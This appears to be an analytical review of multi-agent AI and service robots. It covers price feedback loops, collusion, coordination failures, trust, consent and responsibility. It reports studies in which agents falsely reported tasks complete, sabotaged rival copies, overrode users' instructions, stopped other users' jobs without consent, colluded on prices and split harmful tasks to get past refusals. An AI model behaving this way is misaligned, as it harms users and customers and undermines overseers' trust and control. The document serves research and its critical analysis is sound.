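Each rule is harmless by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, the first program would settle at $99.83 and the second at $127.06, so neither seller would have found the problem by testing its program alone. When the programs react to each other, prices climb if the factors by which they multiply each other's price have a product greater than 1. If the second seller had asked for only 0.1% more than the first, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

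The day after the peak, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the second's followed to $134.97. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the climb, since each price depended on the other.

Robots can form the same kind of loop. Suppose two companion robots from different makers share a lounge, and each speaks 5 decibels louder than the loudest sound it hears. Starting from normal speech at 55 decibels, they reach 85 after six turns. Unlike prices, their volume has a physical limit, set by the loudspeakers, but that limit can be well above what is safe or pleasant for the people in the room.

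### Loops without growth

Some feedback loops simply repeat. *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017) describes pairs of Wikipedia editing bots, run by different people, that undid each other's edits for years without anyone noticing. Every bot was meant to improve the encyclopaedia, but their designs differed slightly and no central system coordinated them. Two service robots could get stuck in the same way if a cleaning robot stacked chairs whenever it found them on the floor and a catering robot set them out whenever it found them stacked.

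LLM agents can also trigger harmful behaviour in each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six software agents email accounts, lasting memory and broad control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. The eleven case studies include loops that wasted computing resources, unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another, and libellous claims that agents shared with each other. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when it was not, much like the delivery robot in the care home.

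The study shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are, because the researchers set out to provoke them. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their opportunities to work unprompted. Links between agents sometimes also helped with defence. In one of the failed attacks, agents coordinated about suspicious requests.

Machines can get in each other's way by reacting to the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents chose between resource A, which could complete six jobs, and resource B, which could complete two. With one model, Haiku, all nine agents chose A in all 24 trials after a shared record showed that A had just served a request. Six jobs finished and B went unused. Any single agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed,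 compared with a two-in-three chance at A, but identical agents with identical instructions had no way to settle which of them should switch.

*Adaptive Load Balancing*, a study from 1995, found the same problem in much simpler programs. Agents that pooled their data all picked the least busy resource, which quickly became overloaded. The same should happen with robots choosing between two chargers or two lifts. The remedies for the corridor, a reservation server or some randomness, would help here too.

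### When each owner gains by breaking the deal

The owners in these loops would all have been glad to see them stop, but in a conflict an owner may gain by continuing. Economists call a situation a *social dilemma* when each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two companies run delivery robots in the same hospital and use one charging station. Each company can have its robots charge only when they need to ("share") or occupy the charger whenever it is free ("hoard"). The table gives invented numbers of deliveries per shift, with company A's number first.

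| | Company B shares | Company B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A shares** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **Company A hoards** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B shares, A gets 12 deliveries by hoarding and 10 by sharing. If B hoards, A gets 6 by hoarding and 4 by sharing. A therefore does better by hoarding either way. The same is true of B, so both hoard and get 6 deliveries each instead of 10. Communication would solve the corridor problem, where the robots had the same goal, but here each company has a reason to promise to share and then hoard.

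Repetition can make the promise credible. Suppose each company shares for as long as the other does, and hoards for good after the first breach. A company that breaks the deal gains 2 deliveries once and loses 4 in every later shift. If δ is the weight it gives to the next shift compared with the present one, keeping the deal pays when

4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/3.

The hospital could also charge for hoarding. A fee worth three deliveries would remove the dilemma by cutting the returns from hoarding to 9 and 3, below the 10 and 4 from sharing.

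Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes LLM agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the queue with automated requests. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so no compromise could satisfy all of them. None knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested soon treated each other as deliberate obstacles and began sabotaging each other, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly shutting down programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making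 peace, however, so greater ability did not simply mean better behaviour.

Agents with incompatible instructions should stop and ask a person, and many of the truces ended that way. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers then dropped their users' instructions. Settling the conflict this way was more orderly than sabotage, but the users had not agreed to it.

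### One agent each, or one for everyone

Most shared resources leave room for compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether agents find a compromise, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In some runs a single agent served all the users, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

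| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines that test software before a release | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, and the patients they displaced rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

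In the fourth setting, personal assistants ordered a group meal or made a group booking, and one user had a special request. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the requests about twice as often as the teams did.

Rivalry explains only part of the gap. In the computing budget setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. This looks like the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues suspected in teams with a common task. In the assistant setting, somebody had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent ordered before the message entered its working text.

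Other behaviour was closer to conflict. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A good group score can therefore hide harm to one user, such as the resident who needed to eat early.

Some simple changes worked well. When the ordering system blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, against 46% when the researchers just ran them again. Letting only one agent place the order barely helped (47%). In the clinic, clearer instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent without those instructions.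 A care home could apply the first change with a medicine cabinet that releases a dose only after the delivery robot has fetched the current schedule.

However, the remedies differed between settings, and each needs someone with authority over the shared system or over every agent's instructions. Using a single agent for everyone needs even more agreement, since rival companies may refuse to share their plans with it. The evidence on consent also relies on a Claude model's judgements, which the researchers did not check against human ones.

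### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

The threat of retaliation that can keep two hospital robot companies honest can also keep prices high. If two sellers each keep their price high as long as the other does, and punish any price cut, both earn more at their customers' expense.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, estimates the long-run profit from each, and increasingly chooses the best. They exchanged no messages but consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. A price cut set off a period of low prices, after which both programs gradually returned to high ones. After this happens several times, a program estimates that a price cut will lose more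 money than it brings in.

In 2024 Fish and colleagues found that LLM sellers also colluded without instructions to do so, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Changing the wording of the instructions altered how high prices went but did not remove the effect. Those sellers were nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sellers that differed, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" sellers to maximise long-run profit and "short-sighted" ones to maximise immediate profit.

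| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted LLMs | About 0% |
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM | 10% |
| Two LLMs, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient LLM and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Four patient LLMs | 11% |
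| Five patient LLMs | 3% |

Most of these results fit the reasoning about the charger. A short-sighted seller has a low δ, so the threat of later punishment does little to deter it. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot tell when to punish. But a difference in size between the two models hardly mattered, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed. A regulator therefore cannot assume that every kind of difference between sellers will protect customers.

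The way a company uses a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, where high prices are hardest to maintain. LLMs that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could still keep prices high against copies of themselves. LLMs that saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised a range of prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference. Most of the ordinary learning programs in the study also ended near the competitive price, so Calvano and colleagues' finding does not hold for every method and market.

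Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. The price matching is weaker evidence of collusion, since sellers with identical costs may also match prices when they compete hard.

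All of these markets were simulated. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who studied human-run businesses and found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them.

### Habits that no owner chose

Groups of LLM agents can also settle on conventions that nobody set for them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining points if its partner had picked the same one and losing points otherwise. It could see its last five encounters but had no information about the rest of the group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round.

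Groups settled on some letters more often than chance would predict, even when single agents had no preference. With only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference, but by their third encounter they chose it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. These small differences added up as agents met others that already favoured M, so an owner who tested one agent at its first encounter would not have detected the bias.

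The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the agents may simply be repeating what they learned from published research. When they showed the instructions to a range of models, most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models treated the game as having a single opponent. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have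 agreed. Prior knowledge also does not explain why particular letters win or why a minority can overturn them.

The reply is convincing on those last two points. The objection matters most to people who want to use LLMs to stand in for human societies. It matters less to an owner whose agents have developed a bad habit, because the owner has the same problem whether the habit came from the agents' training or from interacting with each other.

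Larger groups may not be safer. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can strengthen or override the models' individual biases, or create new ones, and that the effect of group size depends on the model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got bigger.

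### Abilities that only the group has

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a network of agents could gain abilities that none of its members has. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Safety research mostly expects AGI to arrive as one system from one developer, which can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might instead arise as a "patchwork":

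1. Individual agents are good at some tasks and poor at others, and they have different tools.
2. Cheap specialists are often a better buy than one very capable model, so many kinds of agent will be in use.
3. Common protocols let these agents find one another and pass on work.
4. The network as a whole could then cover every kind of task, perhaps without anyone noticing when it reached that point.

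Their example is a financial report produced by four agents. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them by running code, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone, because the designer divided the tools among them. One agent with all the tools might manage the whole job, so a fair test would compare the group with a single agent that has the same tools, information and computing budget.

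Anthropic ran the closest test, in which 45 cooperating agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266, or about ten per million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Agents working separately found 21, or about three per million. However, about half of the group's finds were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents, and within that code Anthropic judged the two methods roughly equal for the same amount of computing. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so there is clearer evidence that cooperation changed which flaws the agents found than that it made the search more efficient.

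In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents did worse than a single agent at choosing between two options. The decisive facts were split among the four, while the single agent had all of them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while the single agent was almost always right. Paliskara and colleagues cite similar findings by others, including that a single agent often matches a team built from the same model.

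Some evidence suggests that groups of agents can do things that a single agent could not. OpenAI used many agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, though one agent might also have succeeded with enough time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board during an attack on another company. They picked up techniques that other agents had posted, and Anderson thinks the attack might have failed without those techniques. A group may also do things that its members would refuse to do, as Hagag and colleagues found when a planner split harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps.

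The evidence so far supports only a weaker claim than the one about AGI, which is that links can help a group search more widely, share techniques and get past refusals. The first step of the argument is also becoming less convincing, because if single agents keep improving as fast as Reid and colleagues describe, one of them may reach general ability before any patchwork does. Testing groups as well as individual agents is still worthwhile because it would also catch these smaller gains.

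### Which results apply to service robots

The results on feedback and crowding transfer most easily because they require only that machines react to one another or to the same signal. The charger dilemma can arise wherever machines with separate owners share a scarce resource, which is common in hospitals.

The findings about unread messages, idle agents and drifting conventions come from studies of LLMs that exchange or read text. They are relevant to a robot if an LLM plans its work and retains information about past encounters. A robot that follows fixed traffic rules will not drift into a new convention, although its rules may conflict with those of another maker's robots.

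Collusion on price requires a machine that sets prices repeatedly and can observe its rivals. The software that sets fares for a robotaxi company might meet both conditions, unlike a delivery robot in a care home, which meets neither. A household robot could also encounter collusion when it buys things. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of LLM shopping agents, without any agreement between them. A companion robot that orders groceries would be exposed to the same strategies, at its owner's expense.

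## How people respond when robots talk to each other

People who live or work beside linked robots can see the machines but usually not the messages that pass between them. They therefore judge the robots by outward signs, such as a spoken sentence, a beep or a familiar voice, which can be misleading. Most experiments on these signs were small or took place online, and the robots generally spoke scripted lines.

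### Silent exchanges

In an early experiment, Williams, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) had participants command robots in a simulated nuclear disaster. The robots passed information to each other either in speech or covertly. *From One to Another* (Tan, Reig and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants described the covert exchanges as creepy. But it also cites a study by Fraune and Šabanović in which bystanders felt much the same about simple robots whether the robots communicated loudly, silently or not at all.

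Tan and colleagues then tested how people respond when the robots serving them communicate silently. Each of 36 participants asked a Baxter, a stationary humanoid robot acting as receptionist, for help finding a room. The Baxter summoned a wheeled guide robot that could only beep. A third of the participants got no sign that the Baxter had passed on their request. Another third heard it announce that it had sent the details, and the rest heard it recite the request aloud. The robots communicated wirelessly in every case, so the speech was only for the participant's benefit.

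People liked the Baxter more when it recited the request (6.60 on a nine-point scale) than when it stayed silent (4.55). At the end of the session, they rated the guide's competence at 6.28 out of 7 after the recited request, 6.25 after a bare announcement and 5.32 after silence. Trust in the guide averaged 6.0 out of 7 and did not differ significantly, perhaps because the guide had already led everyone successfully in a practice run, leaving little room for an announcement to raise it.

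Each version had only 12 participants. The Baxter turned its head and arms towards the guide only when it announced or recited, so the movement may explain part of the gain.

Robots that exchange sounds people cannot understand may provoke a worse response than robots that communicate silently. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock (2023), in *Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?*, compared robots communicating silently, in beeps, and in ordinary language. Beeping lowered trust and made people feel more excluded than the other two did. The researchers suggest that people are over-sensitive to signs that others are shutting them out. Adding beeps so that people notice an exchange could therefore make them more uneasy about it.

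### Being handed from one robot to another

Each participant in the receptionist experiment went through the handover three times. The Baxter either spoke to the participant on the guide's behalf, gave the guide a plain order, or greeted and thanked it. The guide behaved the same way each time, but different coloured decorations made it look like a different robot. Participants rated its likeability at 5.04 when the Baxter was polite to it and 3.99 when the Baxter spoke for it. Of the 36 participants, 24 preferred the guide from the polite version, although the Baxter's politeness was no evidence of whether the guide knew the way.

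Trust, as well as liking, can transfer from one machine to another. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people in Japan an animated video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Before and after the video, participants rated their trust in a second machine, which they had not yet seen perform its own task. For half of them, the second machine was a truck that would also park, and for the other half it was a drone that would carry luggage through a city. Trust in the second machine rose by about the same amount in both groups. One participant expected the drone to do well because the car had parked smoothly.

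The videos also differed in who seemed to be in control. In some, a cartoon character moved from the first machine to the second, while in others each machine had its own character, with its own name and voice. General trust in the second machine rose less when the characters were separate. But neither arrangement differed significantly from having no character, so separate identities seem to limit the rise in trust only weakly, if at all.

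These results call for some caution. Every participant saw the car succeed. No comparison group only answered the questions twice, so seeing the task explained may have raised some ratings by itself. Okuoka and colleagues also did not check whether participants realised that the two machines were different, and they did not test failures or social robots.

If trust moves between robots this easily, it will often be misplaced, because a record of success is evidence about the machine that produced it. A resident might watch a companion robot give 20 correct reminders. If each reminder had the same chance of being wrong, that record rules out an error rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, which is modest evidence even about the companion. It is evidence about the delivery robot only to the extent that the two share whatever made the reminders correct, such as the same medicine schedule.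 The resident can't see what they share, since two robots that look alike may run different software versions, while a delivery cart and a talking tabletop robot may depend on the same server.

Trusting a second robot because of the first is more likely to be a mistake in a handover, which often happens because the first robot cannot do the job. The Baxter could not drive, so it called the guide. What a visitor learned from talking to the Baxter had little bearing on whether the guide would avoid the stairs. But it can be reasonable to extend doubt about one robot to the rest of its fleet. If a software fault makes one of 20 identical robots drop a tray, staff have good reason to watch the other 19.

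### One robot's voice from another robot's body

People may also separate a robot's body from the identity that speaks through it. Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) proposed Deconstructed Trustee Theory, which holds that people can trust a body and an identity to different degrees. They tested it online with 210 people, using a video of two Astrobees, free-flying robots from the International Space Station. A purple one called Bumble flew away to work, while a yellow one called Honey stayed with the viewer. The yellow body then reported an air leak.

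Bumble had discovered the leak in some videos and caused it in others. Participants heard the report either in Honey's voice or in Bumble's, which came out of the yellow body as if Bumble had briefly taken it over. Participants then rated the reliability and capability of each body and each identity separately.

The names were a weakness, because "Honey" may sound warm and feminine and "Bumble" incompetent. In 2024 Bejarano and Williams, in *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, repeated the experiment with 189 people and plainer names, Andrew and Tyler or Sarah and Lauren. The robots' apparent gender made no difference. The original findings held up only in part:

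| Finding in 2021 | Replication |
|---|---|
| When the purple robot caused the leak, its identity lost more trust than its body (capability only) | Found again, for both capability and reliability |
| The yellow body seemed a less reasonable thing to trust when the other robot's voice came out of it | Not found |
| People trusted the yellow body less than its own identity | Not found |

Bejarano and Williams found that when another identity spoke through the yellow body, participants trusted both the body and its own identity less. Participants also trusted the yellow body less when it reported that the purple robot had caused a leak, whichever voice gave the report. The researchers describe this as shooting the messenger.

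That reaction could be fairer than it sounds, because a fault in one robot is some evidence against another from the same maker. But a companion robot that correctly tells the nurse that the delivery robot missed a dose may lose the staff's confidence as a result. This gives a maker that wants people to like its robots a reason to keep them from reporting each other's mistakes.

These findings all come from people watching short videos in which names and voices were the only signs of identity. Results could differ in a care home where staff work with the same robots for months. The finding that held up best is that people blame the character more than the hardware. If an operator gives its whole fleet one name and one voice, one robot's mistake could therefore damage trust in all of them. That is appropriate if the robots share the fault, but unwarranted if the problem is limited to one robot,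 such as a worn wheel.

### Robots that agree with each other

A person may also have to decide whether to believe several robots at once. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested this with a task the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Participants say which of three lines matches a fourth in length. The right answer is obvious, but the others in the group answer first, and on 12 of 18 questions they all give the same wrong answer. In Asch's experiment, people went along with the group on about a third of those 12 questions.

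Sixty adults did the task, 20 of them alone, 20 with three people who were in on the experiment, and 20 with three Naos, humanoid robots 58 centimetres tall. Adults in the human group made significantly more mistakes than adults working alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. Adults in the robot group did not make significantly more mistakes than adults working alone.

Children aged seven to nine reacted differently. The 21 who worked alone scored 87%, while the 22 who worked with the robots scored 75%, according to the University of Plymouth, where the research took place. Of the wrong answers children gave alongside the robots, 74% matched the robots' answers. Random mistakes would have matched about half the time if children were equally likely to choose either wrong line. On questions the robots answered correctly, the children with them did no worse than those working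 alone, so the robots had not just distracted them.

The children may have been deferring to the adult who had introduced the robots. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be pressure exerted through robots, since somebody always owns or runs them. The experiment also did not test children with human peers, so it cannot show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do.

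The experiment does not show that adults are safe from the influence of robot groups. With 20 adults in each group, it could have missed a small effect, and taller robots might have had more influence. The task also had an obvious answer. When people do not know the answer, they may follow others for information as well as to fit in. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students who resisted a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, cites an experiment in which computers, robots and humans had a similar influence of this kind. A nurse who did not see whether a resident took a pill has more reason to rely on others for information than someone comparing lines on a screen.

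For linked robots, the most important detail is that one laptop controlled all three Naos. The robots had different voices, eye colours and names (Snap, Crackle and Pop), and the experimenter treated them as individuals, so the children faced one opinion that looked like three. The same can happen by accident when several robots repeat a claim from a single source or run on the same LLM.

Vollmer and colleagues also note that in Asch's work, conformity fell sharply if even one member of the group gave a different answer. Robots that share a model and a data feed are less likely to give different answers, so shared software may remove this protection. An operator could at least avoid a false show of agreement by having only one robot report each claim.

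Vollmer and colleagues recorded the children's answers instead of asking how the robots had affected them, which makes this stronger evidence than a questionnaire. Children's own accounts can be inaccurate. In *Who will you imitate?*, a study of children playing a movement game with one Nao robot at school, the children said they had copied the robot's odd movements more than the video showed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right. Adults may do something similar when they rate their trust in a robot with its designers present.

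### What robots pass on about people

A robot can also tell other machines about a person. In *AI Gossip* (2025), the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that chatbots can gossip, that is, pass on unflattering judgements about an absent person, even if they understand nothing they produce. They worry most about gossip between bots, because the norms that restrain human gossips do not apply and a judgement can grow more exaggerated as it spreads unnoticed.

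Robots can harm people by sharing opinions about them, even if the robots have no motives. Suppose a companion robot's notes describe a resident as confused, and a delivery robot receives them. When she complains that her pills never came, the system may give her complaint less weight than the delivery robot's own record. She can't dispute a description that she doesn't know exists. Opinions about people need stricter limits than facts because a medicine time can be checked against a schedule, while "confused" has no similar reference.

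People often misjudge what information one robot has received from another, which can weaken consent as a safeguard. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 34 of 36 participants believed that the guide knew their destination, but only 17 believed that it knew their name. Some explained that a robot that could not speak had no use for a name. Yet 24 participants had heard the Baxter say their name to the guide, so at least seven of them did not conclude that the guide knew it. People seem to infer what a robot knows from what it visibly does, which is unreliable because a silent delivery cart can store as much information as a talking companion robot.

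Consent given to one robot should cover another only where the person could reasonably have expected the transfer. The number of machines matters less than who runs them and what they do with the information. Suppose a resident tells her companion robot that she is sleeping badly and agrees that it may remember this. Her consent plausibly extends to the same operator's night robot if that robot uses the information to avoid waking her, but it does not extend to a cleaning company's robot or to a sales system that would offer her a mattress.

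An operator could reasonably object that asking residents, some of whom have dementia, before every transfer would exhaust them, and that people who agree to the tenth request of the day are not really deciding. This is a good reason not to ask about every message, and also to send less information. For example, the night robot needs an instruction to avoid a particular door until seven, but it doesn't need the reason to do its job.

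A resident also has to be able to withdraw consent. If she changes her mind, the information has to be deleted from every machine that received it, just as a correction has to reach all of them. When the machines belong to several companies, all of the companies need to have accepted a rule for this. Robots may also happen to record visitors and staff, who have usually not consented, and a resident cannot consent for them.

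Bejarano, Winkle and Williams examine arguments for and against giving robots identities that hide how the machines share their computing. Separate names and voices may help people avoid trusting an untested robot just because another has succeeded. But they also suggest that a secret told to one robot stays with it, which is false if the robots share a memory. A single name for the whole fleet makes the shared memory clearer but the differences in skill harder to see. Giving robots separate identities and stating plainly what they share seems the better choice, since staff have to judge each machine's work every day.

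### Announcing exchanges aloud

The robots could make such a statement each time they exchange information. The case for this is strongest when a person nearby can correct the message. If the delivery robot in the care home had announced "Dose given" in the resident's room, she could have objected before the companion robot repeated the claim to the nurse. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that people would also think better of robots that did this.

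Speech is slow, however. At 150 words a minute, a sentence such as "I have told the delivery robot that your medicine is now at eight" takes about five seconds. Two humanoids carrying a load together could not say every message aloud. If twenty robots each made just six such announcements an hour, they would talk for ten minutes of every hour, and people would soon stop listening. One participant in Tan and colleagues' study had heard only short exchanges but still thought that others might find them irritating.

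Announcements can also expose the private information they are supposed to protect. If a robot recites a resident's medicine aloud, her roommate hears it too. The guide's competence ratings were as high with the bare announcement as with the full recital. Hearing only "I have sent your new medicine time" gives the resident most of the benefit and reveals much less to her roommate. It is less useful for catching errors, though, because the resident doesn't hear the time and can't notice if it is wrong. A screen that only she can see would let her check the time privately.

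A more serious problem is false reassurance, because a robot's announcement is produced separately from the data it sends and may not match it. The receptionist experiment is an unintended example. In one version, the Baxter told participants that it had passed on their name, destination and walking speed, but the messages that Tan and colleagues describe contained only places to drive to and signals that a step was complete. The participants who doubted that the guide knew their name were therefore probably right. The mismatch was harmless in a laboratory, but it means that people gave higher ratings to robots whose announcements did not describe what they had sent.

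Robots that use an LLM to compose their announcements could make such mismatches more common. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that LLMs' spoken explanations can be convincing but wrong, may not reflect the system's actual reasoning, and can be long enough to disrupt a conversation, especially in a group. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the risk of a mismatch follows from the design, because an LLM that writes a summary can omit or invent an item while the other robot receives the data unchanged.

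A safer design builds the announcement from the message, using fixed wording and filling in the message's values. The robot should also wait to speak until the other machine confirms receipt, since "I have sent it" is no help if the message never arrived. The message could still be false, and hearing "Dose given" aloud may make a tired nurse more confident in it.

On balance, robots should announce an exchange mainly when they are handing a person over to another robot, passing on personal information, or changing something the person is about to rely on. For other exchanges, a record that staff can look up takes less effort and is more exact. Nguyen and colleagues propose a demanding standard for robots among people, who should be able to anticipate, rely on and override the fleet. Ratings of likeability and competence do not measure whether a fleet meets this standard. In a better test,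 robots would exchange a message containing a deliberate error and announce the exchange to only some people. Researchers would then count how many people in each group notice in time to stop the robot.

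## Who is responsible when no single machine caused the harm

After the resident in the care home misses her dose, everyone has an excuse. The maker of the scheduling agent can show that it sent the new time. The maker of the delivery robot can say that the new time never arrived, and that the robot's false report would have done no harm if anyone had checked it. The companion robot repeated the report accurately. The nurse believed a machine that had always been right before. If all the excuses succeed, nobody is held responsible for the missed dose.

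### Many hands

This difficulty arose in government long before it arose with robots. Many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that a person can be blamed only if their act or omission was a cause of the harm and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. People often deny being a cause by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuse cleared one person, it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of any other sufficient act. By this test, if two robots both tell the nurse about the dose, each robot's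 message counts as a cause of the resulting harm, even though the other message would have been enough.

We can use this rule to identify who contributed to the harm, but it doesn't change how much each of them contributed. Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of what the individuals did wrong.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a different problem, which can occur with only one machine. People are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which states what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine learns during use, because its behaviour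 changes after it leaves the factory and learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable.

Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because it saves battery power. While galloping around the flat, it runs into a small child and injures him. The maker did not program the galloping and the parents did not ask for it, so blaming either seems unjust.

Links between machines can open a similar gap even if none of the machines learns. The two pricing programs behind the $23.7 million book on flies followed fixed rules, but a seller who knew only one program's rule could not have predicted the price. Makers cannot solve this problem by testing, because there are too many combinations to test. A robot that might work alongside any of 50 other products has 50 possible partners and 1,225 possible pairs of partners.

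Some harms also begin between machines, where neither maker is clearly in charge, as when one company sent a schedule update that another never received. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that when agents delegate work to other agents, both the decision and the responsibility for it become spread out. Tóth, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *The Dawn of the AI Robots*, expect accountability to disperse most where robots decide more and the moral stakes are higher. It may then lie with designers, users, industry bodies and governments that have little contact with one another. Both works are theoretical, so they give reasons to expect the problem but do not measure how common it is.

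### Scoring each contribution

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much each contribution mattered to an outcome. A contribution that was not a cause scores 0. Any other contribution has a *degree of responsibility* of

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this contribution decisive.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. One voter's choice becomes decisive only if five others switch sides, making the result 6 to 5. The number of switches needed, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's responsibility score is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the result had been 6 to 5 from the start, k would be 0 and each member of the majority would score 1. If we asked only whether the candidate would have won without a given voter's support, we would clear all eleven voters in the 11 to 0 vote. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification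 and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

The responsibility score depends on a causal model, which states what would have happened if each event had been different. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates this with a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, removing either would have prevented it, so each scores 1. If either was enough to start the fire, each scores 1/2.

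A simple model of the care-home case has the resident miss her dose only if four things all happen:

1. The new time does not reach the delivery robot, so it does not bring the medicine.
2. The delivery robot reports the dose as given.
3. The companion robot repeats this to the nurse.
4. The nurse relies on what she hears.

The model assumes that the nurse would have brought the medicine herself if she had heard nothing. Changing any one of the four contributions would then have prevented the harm, so each scores 1.

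Now suppose the nurse also saw the delivery robot's report on a screen, and either message was enough to convince her. Silencing the companion robot would then have helped only if somebody had also switched off the screen. The companion robot and the screen therefore score 1/2 each, while the other three contributions still score 1.

Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model fits the world. But the companies have a stake in the outcome of that argument. The companion robot's maker benefits from insisting that the nurse saw the screen, and checking that claim requires good records.

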